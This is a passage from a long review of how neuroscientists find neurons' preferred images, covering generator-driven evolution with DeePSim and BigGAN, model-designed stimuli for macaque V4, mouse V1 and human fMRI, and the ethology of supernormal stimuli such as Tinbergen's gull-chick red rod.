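*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* supports the same view without using a generator. It found that face cells' preference for objects that look like faces came mostly from individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, and did not require a face-like arrangement. But arrangement can matter for real faces, as Desimone and colleagues found when they rearranged the parts of one. A neuron could therefore respond to local features and also be sensitive to their relative positions.

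### Two generators steered by the same site

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, ran the test with BigGAN on neurons and compared it with XDream's generator, which they call DeePSim. BigGAN learned to make realistic photographs centred on an object. Its code has 256 numbers, of which half set the category and half set the variation within it, such as pose and size. Its pictures are much closer to ImageNet photographs than DeePSim's are, with an FID of about 10 compared with 197.

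DeePSim is more flexible than BigGAN. When Wang and Ponce tried to reproduce random photographs with each generator, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was. They call DeePSim's set of possible images a texture space and BigGAN's an object space, though they use these names as convenient descriptions, not strict categories.

In each session they chose one site in V1, V4 or posterior IT and ran two searches at once, one with each generator. They mixed the pictures from both searches in random order, so that a drift in the recording or in the monkey's alertness would affect both equally. Each search began with 30 codes. A code's score was the site's average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after its picture appeared. The CMA-ES algorithm chose later codes by sampling around a central code, moving the centre towards the codes that scored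 best, and widening the sampling in directions that had raised the response.

Wang and Ponce kept 154 sessions from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the response in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two ($P < 0.01$).

| Area | Sessions | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
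| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

The clear difference between the two generators in V1 comes from only ten sessions, and two of the BigGAN searches there count as successful at the looser threshold of $P < 0.05$. Counting successful searches also puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas and so left it less room to improve.

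The responses at the end of the search avoid this problem and show the same pattern. In V1 and V4, the final DeePSim pictures evoked clearly stronger responses than the final BigGAN pictures, but in posterior IT the difference was not significant. In the sessions where both searches succeeded, V4 sites reached 90 per cent of their highest average response with DeePSim and 78 per cent with BigGAN, while posterior IT sites reached 82 per cent with both. BigGAN was also faster in posterior IT, taking about 18 generations compared with 22.

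The result in V1 is not surprising, because receptive fields there are small. In the 2019 experiments, a V1 field was about 0.8 degrees across and the picture was 3 degrees across, so the field covered about 7 per cent of the picture. A search for the best edge has to control that small patch. DeePSim can change the patch fairly freely, but BigGAN probably has to change the whole object to change the edge.

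In posterior IT, the two generators' pictures evoked equal average responses, but the timing differed. DeePSim's pictures evoked stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and BigGAN's from 110 milliseconds onwards. Because a search maximizes the average response over a fixed window, a different window could have changed which generator did better, and perhaps the pictures themselves. Wang and Ponce also measured tuning curves by changing the final BigGAN code in steps.

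#### Different pictures with a part in common

At one site in posterior IT, DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN ended with a bird-like animal on grass. The two pictures evoked about the same response. Both had a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN picture and stood almost alone in the DeePSim one. At another site, both pictures had an orange-red patch in the same place, inside a dark, rounded object in one and in a jumble of colours in the other.

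Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so Wang and Ponce looked for the shared parts across all their data. For each search, they used the features that AlexNet computes at each position in a picture to predict the site's responses. The positions with the best predictions showed which region mattered, and the regression weights there showed which features mattered. The median correlation between weights was 0.13 for the two searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites.

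Wang and Ponce also compared the final pictures as wholes, using the late features of another network. Pictures from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, and pictures from different sites 0.397. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so in many pairs the common part is hard to detect. This may be because a small shared part has little effect on a comparison of whole pictures, or because some sites respond to two unrelated things. Wang and Ponce favour shared parts as the general explanation but accept that unrelated preferences may contribute at certain moments in the response.

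In 2019, Ponce and colleagues described the pictures from IT as usually showing intact objects with several features in a definite arrangement, rather than disconnected parts. But when two generators are used for the same neuron, the arrangement mostly differs between their pictures, and only a part or two is shared. A whole brown object on a plain background may therefore be less informative about the neuron than the dark spots on it.

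#### What comes from the generator

An evolved picture depends on both the neuron, which supplies the function $f$ in the definition of a preferred stimulus, and the generator, which fixes the set $X$ of permitted pictures. The generator's influence is clearest in a flaw that Ponce and colleagues noticed in some of their pictures, a patch with a stereotyped shape just to the right of the centre. It appeared in the same position for different neurons and also in some simulated searches, so no neuron's selectivity could have caused it. Other biases of a generator are harder to recognize because they look like something a neuron might prefer.

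Repeating the search with a second generator changes $X$ but not $f$. A feature that appears with both generators is more likely to reflect the neuron, and one that appears with only one may come from that generator. Neither inference is certain. A neuron with several preferred images could produce two unrelated pictures, both accurate, and the generators may share biases because both learned from ImageNet. Comparing pictures from different sites helps detect shared biases, which would make those pictures alike too.

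The same comparison could test Bardon and colleagues' conclusion about face neurons, since a generator that makes realistic objects would be more likely to produce a face if the neurons responded most strongly to faces. BigGAN is not ideal for this because none of the ImageNet categories it learned is for human faces.

Wang and Ponce considered a simpler explanation for their results, that BigGAN is harder to steer. If that were the reason, DeePSim would have had an advantage in every area, but it had no advantage in posterior IT. However, the generators differ in architecture, training and code length, and the experiments do not show which of these differences matters to the neurons. The labels "texture" and "object" describe only the most visible difference between the two spaces.

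Network units were poor substitutes for neurons in this comparison. Wang and Ponce ran the paired searches on units in convolutional networks, and DeePSim produced higher activations in every layer, including the final one, whose units stand for object categories. The gap shrank in the deepest layers but, unlike in posterior IT, never closed. A researcher who tested only network units would therefore have chosen DeePSim for every brain area. Wang and Ponce advise using several generators in any experiment of this kind and suggest trying diffusion models next.

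## Driving and controlling cortical neurons with images designed on a model

XDream has no gradient to follow, and the pictures it evolves for one site are of little use for the next. Another way to find a neuron's preferred image is to put a model between the search and the brain:

1. Record the responses of many neurons to hundreds or thousands of images.
2. Fit a network that predicts each neuron's response from the image.
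3. Run gradient ascent on the model neuron, as on any other network unit.
4. Show the resulting image to the real neuron and measure its response.

A network fitted in this way is called a digital twin of the recorded neurons. The image it predicts will drive a neuron most strongly is called that neuron's most exciting input, or MEI. The long part of the search now runs on a computer, so it isn't limited by how long an animal will fixate. But as Olah objected, an image that excites the model may not excite the neuron, and only recording the neuron's response to the image can show whether it does.

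### Fitting a model neuron

*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The group had described a two-monkey version a year earlier in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018). In that version, the researchers recorded each V4 site's responses to 640 images and set half aside to test the model, which left only 320 responses per site to fit it.

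That is far too few to train a deep network from scratch. The group therefore took AlexNet, already trained to classify photographs, kept its weights fixed, and fitted only the mapping from its third convolutional layer to the recorded sites. Even so, the layer produces 384 maps of 13 by 13 positions, or 64,896 activations, and a separate weight for each would leave about 200 unknowns for every response. One way the group dealt with this was to compress the activations into fewer dimensions before fitting. To reduce the error further, they also fitted the location of a site's receptive field separately from the features the site responds to. In the simplest form of this method, each site has one weight for each position and one for each map, or 553 weights. This assumes that a site responds to the same features throughout its receptive field.

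With enough neurons, one can train the whole network on their responses instead. Walker, Sinz and Tolias (2019) recorded more than 2,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. In their network, all the neurons shared three convolutional layers, and each had its own linear step at the end. Every image therefore supplied thousands of responses for training the shared layers, and no part of the network came from a classifier.

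Because a neuron's responses are noisy, no model can predict them perfectly. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by showing some images repeatedly. The network that Walker and colleagues trained reached an average of 77.8 per cent of this ceiling across 37,379 neurons. It outperformed a version without the nonlinear steps, which could compute only a weighted sum of the pixels followed by an output curve.

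### Pushing V4 sites past their natural maximum

For the 2018 experiment, Bashivan and colleagues implanted an array of 96 electrodes in V4 of each of two macaques. They refer to recording sites because an electrode may pick up several neurons, and 75 sites responded reliably enough to use. On each trial the monkey saw five to seven images, each shown for a tenth of a second and followed by a grey interval of the same length. Each of the 640 images showed a computer-rendered object at a random angle, pasted onto an unrelated photograph.

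One of the group's two goals, which they called "stretch," was to make a single site fire faster than it had for any of the 640 images. For each site, the group started from five different sets of random pixels and adjusted each set in 700 gradient steps, using the model of that site. The five resulting images looked alike but different from the images for other sites.

The other goal was a "one-hot" state, in which one site fires strongly while all the other recorded sites stay at baseline, which the group defined as their response to pixel noise. If $f_t$ is the predicted response of the target site and $f_j$ and $b_j$ are the predicted response and baseline of each other site, one way to write this goal is

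$$\max_x \; f_t(x) - \lambda \sum_{j \neq t} \bigl(f_j(x) - b_j\bigr)^2.$$

The group showed the monkeys the images on later days, by which time an electrode might have shifted to different neurons. To check for this, they also showed a fixed set of 25 images every day and dropped the sites whose responses to that set had changed. This left 62 sites, and the table pools the results from both monkeys.

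| Goal | Model found no usable image | Site reached 95% of its natural maximum | Site exceeded its natural maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 3 of 62 | 54 of 62 | 41 of 62 |
| One-hot | 21 of 62 | 33 of 62 | 19 of 62 |

"Natural maximum" here means the highest response to any of 640 composite pictures. This is a modest standard, since Xiao and Kreiman found that small image sets fall far short, although noise probably inflates the highest of 640 measured responses a little. The table therefore shows that two thirds of the sites responded more to a computed image than to anything in a fairly small collection, but not that computed images would beat every photograph.

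In the stretch condition, the search found an image for 59 of the 62 sites, but only 41 sites exceeded their natural maximum. The model's errors may not explain all of this difference, because the group counted a search as successful if the predicted response was higher than the response to noise, a much lower threshold than the natural maximum.

Bashivan and colleagues (2019) tried to activate one neural site strongly while suppressing the others, in populations of 5 to 40 sites. They report that their images pushed targeted sites beyond naturally occurring activity levels and controlled sites independently even when their receptive fields overlapped. They describe this control as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

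### What control means, and what a failure tells

Control here means that the experimenters choose a pattern of firing rates in advance and compute an image that should produce it. They measure the response at each site as the average firing rate over a short window after the image appears. The image is fixed before the monkey sees it, so the experimenters cannot correct errors while the neurons are responding. The chosen pattern does not specify the activity of neurons between the electrodes, and the experiment does not test what the monkey perceives.

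A one-hot state can be out of reach even with a perfect model. Suppose two sites respond to weighted sums of the same two pixel values, the target with weights $(1, 0)$ and its neighbour with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the norm of the image cannot exceed 1. The best image for the target is $(1, 0)$, which gives it a response of 1 but also gives the neighbour 0.8. To keep the neighbour at zero, the image has to be at right angles to the neighbour's weights. The best such image, $(0.6, -0.8)$, gives the target a response of 0.6. That response would fall to 0.31 if the correlation between the two sets of weights were 0.95 instead of 0.8, and to zero if the weights were identical. Each further neighbour can rule out another direction. Some of the difference between the two rows of the table must therefore come from preferences that the sites share.

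Knowing where an attempt failed helps explain why. If the search on the model finds no image, as happened for 21 of the one-hot targets, the sites may be too similar to separate, or the model may wrongly treat them as similar. If the model predicts a strong response and the site does not give one, the model is wrong about that site for that image, unless the recording has drifted. That image can then serve as a training example where the model is weak. Testing the model on new photographs seldom exposes such errors, because those photographs resemble the ones used to fit it.

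Bashivan and colleagues designed the experiment in response to two complaints about deep networks as models of the ventral stream. One was that researchers tested the models on the same kinds of images used to build them, so nobody knew how far the predictions would extend. The other was that a network with millions of weights is too complicated to count as an understanding of anything. Control answers the first complaint quite well, since the computed images look nothing like the pictures used for fitting. It answers the second only in part, because a person may find a model useful for setting the firing of chosen sites and still be unable to say in words what the sites respond to. Driving a site past its natural maximum does not by itself show that a model is accurate, because XDream does it with no model of the neuron. The one-hot results are better evidence, since they depend on the model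 being right about many sites at once. Bashivan and colleagues also make the testable prediction that more accurate networks would give more accurate control.

### Inception loops in the mouse

Walker and colleagues call their version an inception loop, though the network is not one of the Inception classifiers. On the first day they showed each awake mouse 5,000 natural images once and another 100 images ten times, each for half a second. With the grey intervals, this took about an hour and a half. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons by two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope measures the fluorescence that rises inside a neuron when it fires. Overnight they trained the network and computed the MEIs. On the following days they showed the MEIs to the same neurons, after locating them again with a three-dimensional anatomical scan.

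Mice cannot be asked to fixate, and running or arousal changes how strongly their neurons respond. The network therefore had an extra part that shifted the neurons' receptive fields according to measured eye position, and another that scaled each neuron's predicted response according to pupil size and running.

Researchers had a clear expectation of what an MEI should look like in V1, unlike in V4. In the standard models, both simple and complex cells respond most to a Gabor patch, a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. But the MEIs of many mouse neurons contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular dotted textures. Different random starts led to the same image, so these shapes were not accidents of the search.

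The group chose 150 neurons in each mouse and compared each neuron's response to its MEI with its responses to several alternatives. They gave the MEIs the same average brightness and contrast. One alternative was the image preferred by the purely linear version of the model. Another was the best Gabor patch for each model neuron, which they found by trying a fine grid of positions, sizes, orientations and stripe widths. They also cropped 5,000 new natural images to the MEI's size and position, matched them to its contrast, and used the model to pick the one that should excite the neuron most. They showed that image both cropped and whole.

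| Alternative to the MEI | Neurons that responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image of the linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, whole | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches is the most decisive. The model picked the best patch for each neuron, so a poor choice of orientation or size is unlikely to explain the patch's weaker effect. The comparisons with natural images are closer. Of the 150 neurons, 11 responded significantly more to the cropped natural image than to their MEI, compared with about four expected by chance at the group's threshold. The model therefore probably missed the best stimulus for a few neurons. Across all 750 neurons, the average correlation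 between predicted and measured responses to the MEIs was 0.68, which is good but well short of perfect.

The MEI excited the neuron more than the linear model's image did, but it was not a better estimate of the neuron's linear filter. The researchers used each image as a filter, multiplying it with new images and comparing the summed products with the neuron's responses. The linear model's image predicted the responses better. It is the best single template for a range of natural pictures, whereas the MEI marks the peak of a nonlinear response function that no template describes.

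The odd shapes in the MEIs are common in the natural world. The group searched only 5,000 natural images, yet the best crops closely resembled the MEIs. Such images were rare for any one neuron, however. On average, about 80 of the 5,000 produced more than half the response to the MEI, and two produced more than three quarters of it.

The result comes from neurons that Walker and colleagues selected because they responded reliably and both models predicted their responses reasonably well. These were fewer than one in ten of the neurons recorded. The result also comes from mice, so it provides little direct evidence about cats and monkeys, the animals on which the oriented-line account is based. The researchers suggest that a small animal may benefit from extracting complex features as early as V1, because it has less brain in which to compute them in stages.

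### Single neurons in macaque V4

Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, applied the closed-loop method to the macaque again, this time for single neurons instead of sites. They lowered a 32-contact probe into V4 perpendicular to the surface, so that it sampled most of the depth of the cortex. Over 100 sessions in two monkeys, they isolated more than 1,200 neurons. In each session the monkey saw between 9,000 and about 12,000 greyscale photographs, each for 120 milliseconds. Their model used a middle layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify images, and they fitted only the last step to each neuron.

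Researchers cannot find the same neurons the next day with a probe inserted for one session, so the group had to complete the loop in one day. After the first recording, they fitted the model, chose the six best-predicted neurons, computed their MEIs and showed them while the probe was still in place. To check that they were still recording the same neurons, they compared spike shapes and responses to a repeated set of photographs.

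They tested 55 neurons in one monkey in this way. For comparison, they used the seven crops from 5,000 new photographs that the model predicted would excite the neuron most, matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast. Neurons responded reliably more strongly to their own MEIs than to these crops, and much more strongly than to the MEIs of other neurons. The model's predictions did not get worse beyond natural images, as the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.61 both for ordinary photographs and for the computed images and crops. The model sometimes mispredicted the overall level of firing, which the group attribute to slow drift in some neurons' rates.

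The MEIs showed curves, grids, comb-like or fur-like textures, and in some cases something like an eye. Because the photographs were grey, the MEIs could not reveal a preference for colour, which some V4 neurons have.

The probe's path through the cortex let the researchers test whether neighbouring neurons share a preference, as Tanaka had found in IT by moving an electrode vertically. They showed 25 people two sets of nine MEIs, one from a single session and one mixed from many sessions, and asked which set looked more consistent. On average, people picked the single-session set 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In its assessment of Willeke and colleagues' paper, the journal eLife called the evidence "generally solid" but asked for more controls on where the similarity comes from and how far the results depend on modelling choices. The request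 is fair, because neurons from the same session saw the same photographs on the same day, and every MEI depended on the same layer borrowed from the same classifier, so the similarity may not come entirely from the cortex.

### Models that outlast the recording

A digital twin remains available after the animal is gone, and some recent work relies on this. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* begins with an ordinary inception loop to study invariances, in which the researchers computed images for neurons in mouse V1 and showed them to the same neurons. It then turns to MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a wiring diagram of the same tissue. For this analysis the researchers used a foundation model of mouse visual cortex, a network trained on pooled recordings so that it can be adapted to new neurons. They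 found that neurons tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send them signals, and that the less invariant neurons form more synapses.

These later findings rest on predicted responses. The MICrONS team had to cut the brain into thin slices to map its wiring, so researchers cannot test the predictions by showing that mouse new images. The inception loops in living mice support the method in general, but they do not test the predictions for any particular neuron in the MICrONS dataset.

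Pooling data across animals assumes that their visual systems compute much the same features, so that a network needs only a new last step for each new animal. Qiu, Schmors and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*. They recorded the ends of the nerve fibres that run from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps a mouse respond to threats. A network whose shared layers were trained on two mice, with only the last step fitted to a third, predicted the third mouse's responses better than a network trained on that mouse alone.

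Qiu and colleagues then gave the model looming stimuli, which mimic an approaching predator, and it predicted that only a small subset of the retinal signals was tuned to detect a collision early. The animals had seen natural movies, moving bars and flickering light during the recordings, and the model's predictions for the bars and the flicker matched the recorded responses. The looming responses are still predictions, and the researchers present them as a way to narrow down which signals to test.

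### Images for the human visual cortex

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in humans, so they use fMRI, which measures blood flow. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so an image that drives a voxel excites its neurons as a population and may not be the preferred image of any one of them.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, built their model from responses to a large set of natural movie clips. They ran each frame through Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet, and kept about 78,000 activations from layers throughout the network. They fitted a weighted sum of these activations to each voxel's response. To generate an image for a voxel, they started from noise and optimized it over 2,500 steps, using random transformations and the Fourier parameterization that Olah, Mordvintsev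 and Schubert had used on network units.

Shinkle and Lescroart compared the single-voxel images with earlier findings about each region, but did not show the images to anyone. Images for voxels in V2 had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field where those voxels' receptive fields should be. Images for voxels in face regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for a scene region contained buildings and streets. Images for voxels just behind a known place region contained something like upright bodies. This went beyond known selectivity, and Shinkle and Lescroart say that it needs an experiment.

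They also computed images to maximize the average predicted response in each of five whole regions, including V3 and the regions for faces, bodies and scenes, and showed them to two people in the scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions in one person but only in the face region in the other. They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. V3 and the face and body regions again responded significantly more to their own images.

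These comparisons test whether an image is selective for its region. They do not show that it drives the region more strongly than a good photograph would, which the V4 and mouse experiments set out to test. The evidence for control in humans is therefore weaker, though it does show that an image designed using one group's brain responses can work in another group.

Shinkle and Lescroart argue that nobody can collect enough fMRI data to train a deep network from scratch, so they use one that is already trained. Khosla and Wehbe did train one from scratch, by pooling data from thousands of voxels in four people who had each seen thousands of photographs. In each of the four regions they studied, their network predicted responses about as well as a comparable network trained on a million ImageNet images. It also needed less data to adapt to a new person. In three of the four regions, 100 images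 from that person brought it to more than 78 per cent of its final accuracy, compared with 60 to 67 per cent for the ImageNet network.

An image optimized through Inception V3 is made from features that helped to classify photographs, so an eye in it may reflect the classifier as well as the voxels. Training a network on brain responses alone removes this source of bias, but the network is then trained on far fewer pictures. Khosla and Wehbe's optimized images, including the concentric circles from the network trained without pictures of people, have so far been tested only on the model. Scanning people while they view those circles and photographs of faces would show how much of the face region's response the circles can produce.

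## Supernormal stimuli in animals and optimized images

Evolved and computed images often excite cortical neurons more strongly than any natural picture the experimenters tried. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, had found a similar effect decades earlier using cardboard and paint. They call an artificial stimulus supernormal if it evokes a stronger response than the natural one it exaggerates. The classic cases come from birds and butterflies, and the explanations for them also bear on why a neuron or a network unit would respond most to a stimulus it has never received.

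### The gull chick and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen used such behaviour to find out which features an animal responds to. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) called these features sign stimuli and argued that an innate response depends on only a few of them. A robin defending its territory attacks a bare tuft of red feathers but ignores a stuffed young robin without a red breast. For gulls, he cited Friedrich Goethe, who offered two chicks a stuffed adult head with its red patch and another whose patch he had painted yellow. The chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the one with the yellow patch.

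In 1950 Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck reported that, after they changed the models further, the most effective one was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed end. It looked very little like a gull, but chicks pecked at it more than at a model of their parent's head.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so none had seen a parent, and counted their pecks over 30 seconds. On average, they pecked 21.7 times at the rod, 27 per cent more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a flat card model of an adult's head. The card was a fair substitute for a parent, since other chicks in her study pecked at flat models, solid models and real heads at about the same rate.

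Ross-Smith showed 54 other chicks rods of seven thicknesses. They pecked 13.3 times at a rod 1 millimetre thick, 18.6 times at rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, and 15.7 times at one of 12 millimetres. The best rod was therefore much thinner than a real bill, which is about 16 millimetres deep at the patch, but chicks pecked less at still thinner rods. The white rings also increased pecking. Ten chicks given two red strips side by side, one plain and one with three stripes 3 millimetres wide, pecked the striped one 16.3 times on average and the plain one 1.4 times.

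Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the patch long. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of a head seen from below. The model drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary profile. The idea also doesn't explain the white rings, or why chicks of several gull species that lack a red patch also prefer exaggerated models.

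### The missing experiment

In Tinbergen's original experiment, published in Dutch in 1948, gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although his best-known gull result is that they prefer red to other colours. He later attributed the preference for black to having shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to compensate. In a 2009 essay, Carel ten Cate of Leiden University found that Tinbergen's successive accounts departed further and further from the original figures. The later accounts described an experiment Tinbergen had never carried out, in which each model was shown equally often.

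According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, students on his course suggested repeating the experiment. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports two versions, both using replicas of the original models. In the first, the researchers showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, as in the original experiment, and red did not rank first. In the second, they showed every model equally often, and red moved to the top of an otherwise unchanged ranking. They also confirmed that the extra presentations had made the chicks lose interest in the red model.

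The preference for red held up, and so did Tinbergen's explanation of what had hidden it, but his published account of how he had established it did not. The re-examination covered only the patch. Ross-Smith's experiment is a separate and more direct check on the rod. The flaw would matter in any search for a preferred stimulus, because neurons also respond less to a stimulus that has just been shown. An experimenter who repeats a favourite too often will therefore underrate it.

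### Eggs and butterflies

A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls it back with its bill. Konrad Lorenz, who studied this movement with Tinbergen, found that a gigantic egg also triggers it (Dewey, 2007). Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that preferred a giant egg to its own.

Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, studied such preferences more systematically. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 dummy eggs with different patterns, made others of glass or in square and giant forms, and took them to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. With Jaap Kruijt, he placed two dummies on the rim of a herring gull's nest and noted which one the bird rolled in first. Gulls preferred larger eggs to normal ones, green eggs to the natural brown, and speckled eggs to plain ones. Each gull also tended to start with the egg on one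 particular side. Baerends and Kruijt used this habit to measure the other preferences. They found how much larger the egg on the other side had to be before the gull took it first, which let them express the value of a colour or pattern as a difference in size.

Males of the silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly, chase the flicker of a female's beating wings. Magnus (1958) imitated the flicker mechanically and sped it up. The males preferred flicker far faster than a female's wings could produce, up to about the fastest their eyes could follow.

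### Why exaggeration works

Tinbergen's own general explanation was a rule he took from Alfred Seitz and called heterogeneous summation. The strength of a response depends on the sum of the sign stimuli's contributions, not on which stimuli are present. Male grayling butterflies pursue a dark, fluttering paper model more than a white, gliding one, and painting the white model dark or making it flutter increases pursuit by about the same amount. A rod with no head or eyes can therefore draw a stronger response than a complete head if its redness and contrast add more than the missing parts would have.

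If the effects of features add up, as in a simple cell's weighted sum, the best stimulus lies at the limit of what the experimenter can build. But Tinbergen also showed that the arrangement of features matters. A male stickleback attacks a model with a red belly far more than one with a red back. The summation rule also does not explain why more of a feature should have a greater effect.

#### Peak shift

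Psychologists found a similar effect, called peak shift, in the laboratory. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and gave them nothing for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength. When he then tested other wavelengths, the pigeons pecked most at around 540 nanometres, farther from the unrewarded wavelength than the rewarded light was. Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. He suggested that reward builds up a tendency to respond, non-reward builds up a tendency not to respond, and both spread to similar stimuli. The animal's response to any stimulus is then the difference between the two tendencies.

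Put the rewarded stimulus at $x = 0$ and the unrewarded one at $x = 1$, and let the inhibition be half as strong as the excitation:

$$r(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}.$$

| Stimulus $x$ | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

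The peak is near $x = -0.29$, at a stimulus the animal has never encountered. Excitation is flat at its maximum, so a small step to the left reduces it very little, while inhibition is still falling steeply there. Further left, excitation falls faster than inhibition. The shift is therefore small, and the gain is only about 6 per cent. Spence's theory also wrongly predicts that inhibition can only lower responses. Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their shifted peak than pigeons that had never seen the unrewarded light pecked at theirs.

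#### Stimuli that never occur

John Staddon (1975) pointed out that evolution can produce the same asymmetry. Natural selection acts only on an animal's responses to things it meets. A gull that sat on pebbles or undersized eggs would waste its effort, so selection reduces the response to objects that are too small. No gull lays an egg twice the normal size, so a preference for one does no harm. The pebble plays the role of Hanson's unrewarded light, and there is no equivalent among larger objects. Staddon's argument explains why selection doesn't remove a strong response to giant eggs, but not why the response should rise there, which takes something like Spence's spreading gradients. Cuckoos do exploit such a preference. Their chicks' large, colourful gapes and intense begging seem to stimulate the host parents more than the hosts' own young do. Selection could act in this case, because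 responding harms the hosts.

Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak (1993) asked whether a recognition system needs any special wiring to develop such preferences. They simulated small networks, each with a grid of input cells, a middle layer and one output unit. They changed the weights at random and kept the networks that best distinguished pictures of a male of their own "species" from other pictures. Some pictures that had not been used in the selection, including exaggerated versions of the male, produced a stronger output than the picture the networks had evolved to recognize. Ross-Smith concludes more broadly from this line of work that such biases can push a signal towards a supernormal form even when the exaggeration has no use.

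Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such simple networks are a poor guide to real nervous systems. Their objection still applies to gulls. In artificial networks, however, size turned out not to matter much, since evolved pictures also activated units more strongly than natural photographs did in most layers of the large image classifiers that Xiao and Kreiman tested.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed about a century of experiments on generalization, the spread of a response from one stimulus to similar ones. They found the same regularities in learned and inherited behaviour, and argued that peak shift and supernormal stimuli are essentially one phenomenon that two disciplines had studied separately. The pattern of responses also depended on the kind of stimulus. When wavelength changes, different receptors become active, and responses form a hump whose peak may shift.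 When a sound gets louder, the same receptors become more active, and responses usually keep rising past the trained value. Ten Cate and Rowe preferred to place responses on a continuum according to how much they depend on experience.

None of this easily explains the white rings, which no herring gull has on its bill. Ross-Smith considered whether the rod resembles food. Worms, insect larvae and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed, and chicks in her feeding experiments chose items with these properties. Other researchers had noticed that chicks give peeping calls to models that look like real heads but stay relatively silent while they peck at rods. If the chicks treat the rod as a worm, the rod is not an exaggerated bill, and calling a stimulus supernormal requires knowing which natural stimulus it exaggerates. Ross-Smith found some support for the food idea but could not rule out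 that the response is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

### Caricatures and face cells

Neurons in the macaque's temporal lobe show a similar preference for exaggeration. David Leopold, Igor Bondar and Martin Giese (2006) recorded from IT neurons while monkeys looked at computer-generated human faces. The faces ranged from the average of many people, through a likeness of one individual, to a caricature that enlarged every difference between that individual and the average. Many neurons responded least to the average face and more strongly the further a face was from it, so the caricature evoked a stronger response than the individual's own face.

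Winrich Freiwald, Doris Tsao and Margaret Livingstone (2009) drew cartoon faces from 19 numbers, such as the size of the irises, the distance between the eyes and the ratio of the face's height to its width. They varied each number in 11 steps, and some extremes went beyond anything a real face can have. They recorded from neurons in a face patch, a small brain region where nearly all neurons prefer faces to other objects. A typical neuron was sensitive to about three of the 19 dimensions, and along most of these its response was highest at one end of the range and lowest at the other, so a neuron that preferred large irises responded most to irises larger than any real face could have.

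Like Tinbergen's rule, this suggests a sum with no peak inside the natural range. But both experiments tested only the stimuli the experimenters had drawn, so they don't show how far the rise would continue. With the rods of different thickness, an experimenter who had tried only those of 3 millimetres or more would have wrongly concluded that thinner is always better.

V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein connected supernormal stimuli to neurons in a 1999 paper. They proposed that artists exaggerate what is distinctive about a subject and so activate the same neural mechanisms more strongly than the subject itself does. Ramachandran later applied the idea to the gull. A neuron that detects a bill might follow a crude rule, such as "the more red outline, the better", and the rod would satisfy that rule better than a bill does. Researchers who optimize images have since borrowed the word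 "superstimulus" for the results, but this does not show that optimized images and supernormal stimuli work for the same reason.

### How far the analogy goes

The comparison works best when a response that is useful within the natural range continues beyond it. Responses to large eggs, fast flicker and caricatured faces fit this description. Responses to some of the computed images that pushed V4 sites past their natural maximum may also fit, if those images strengthen features that photographs contain in weaker form.

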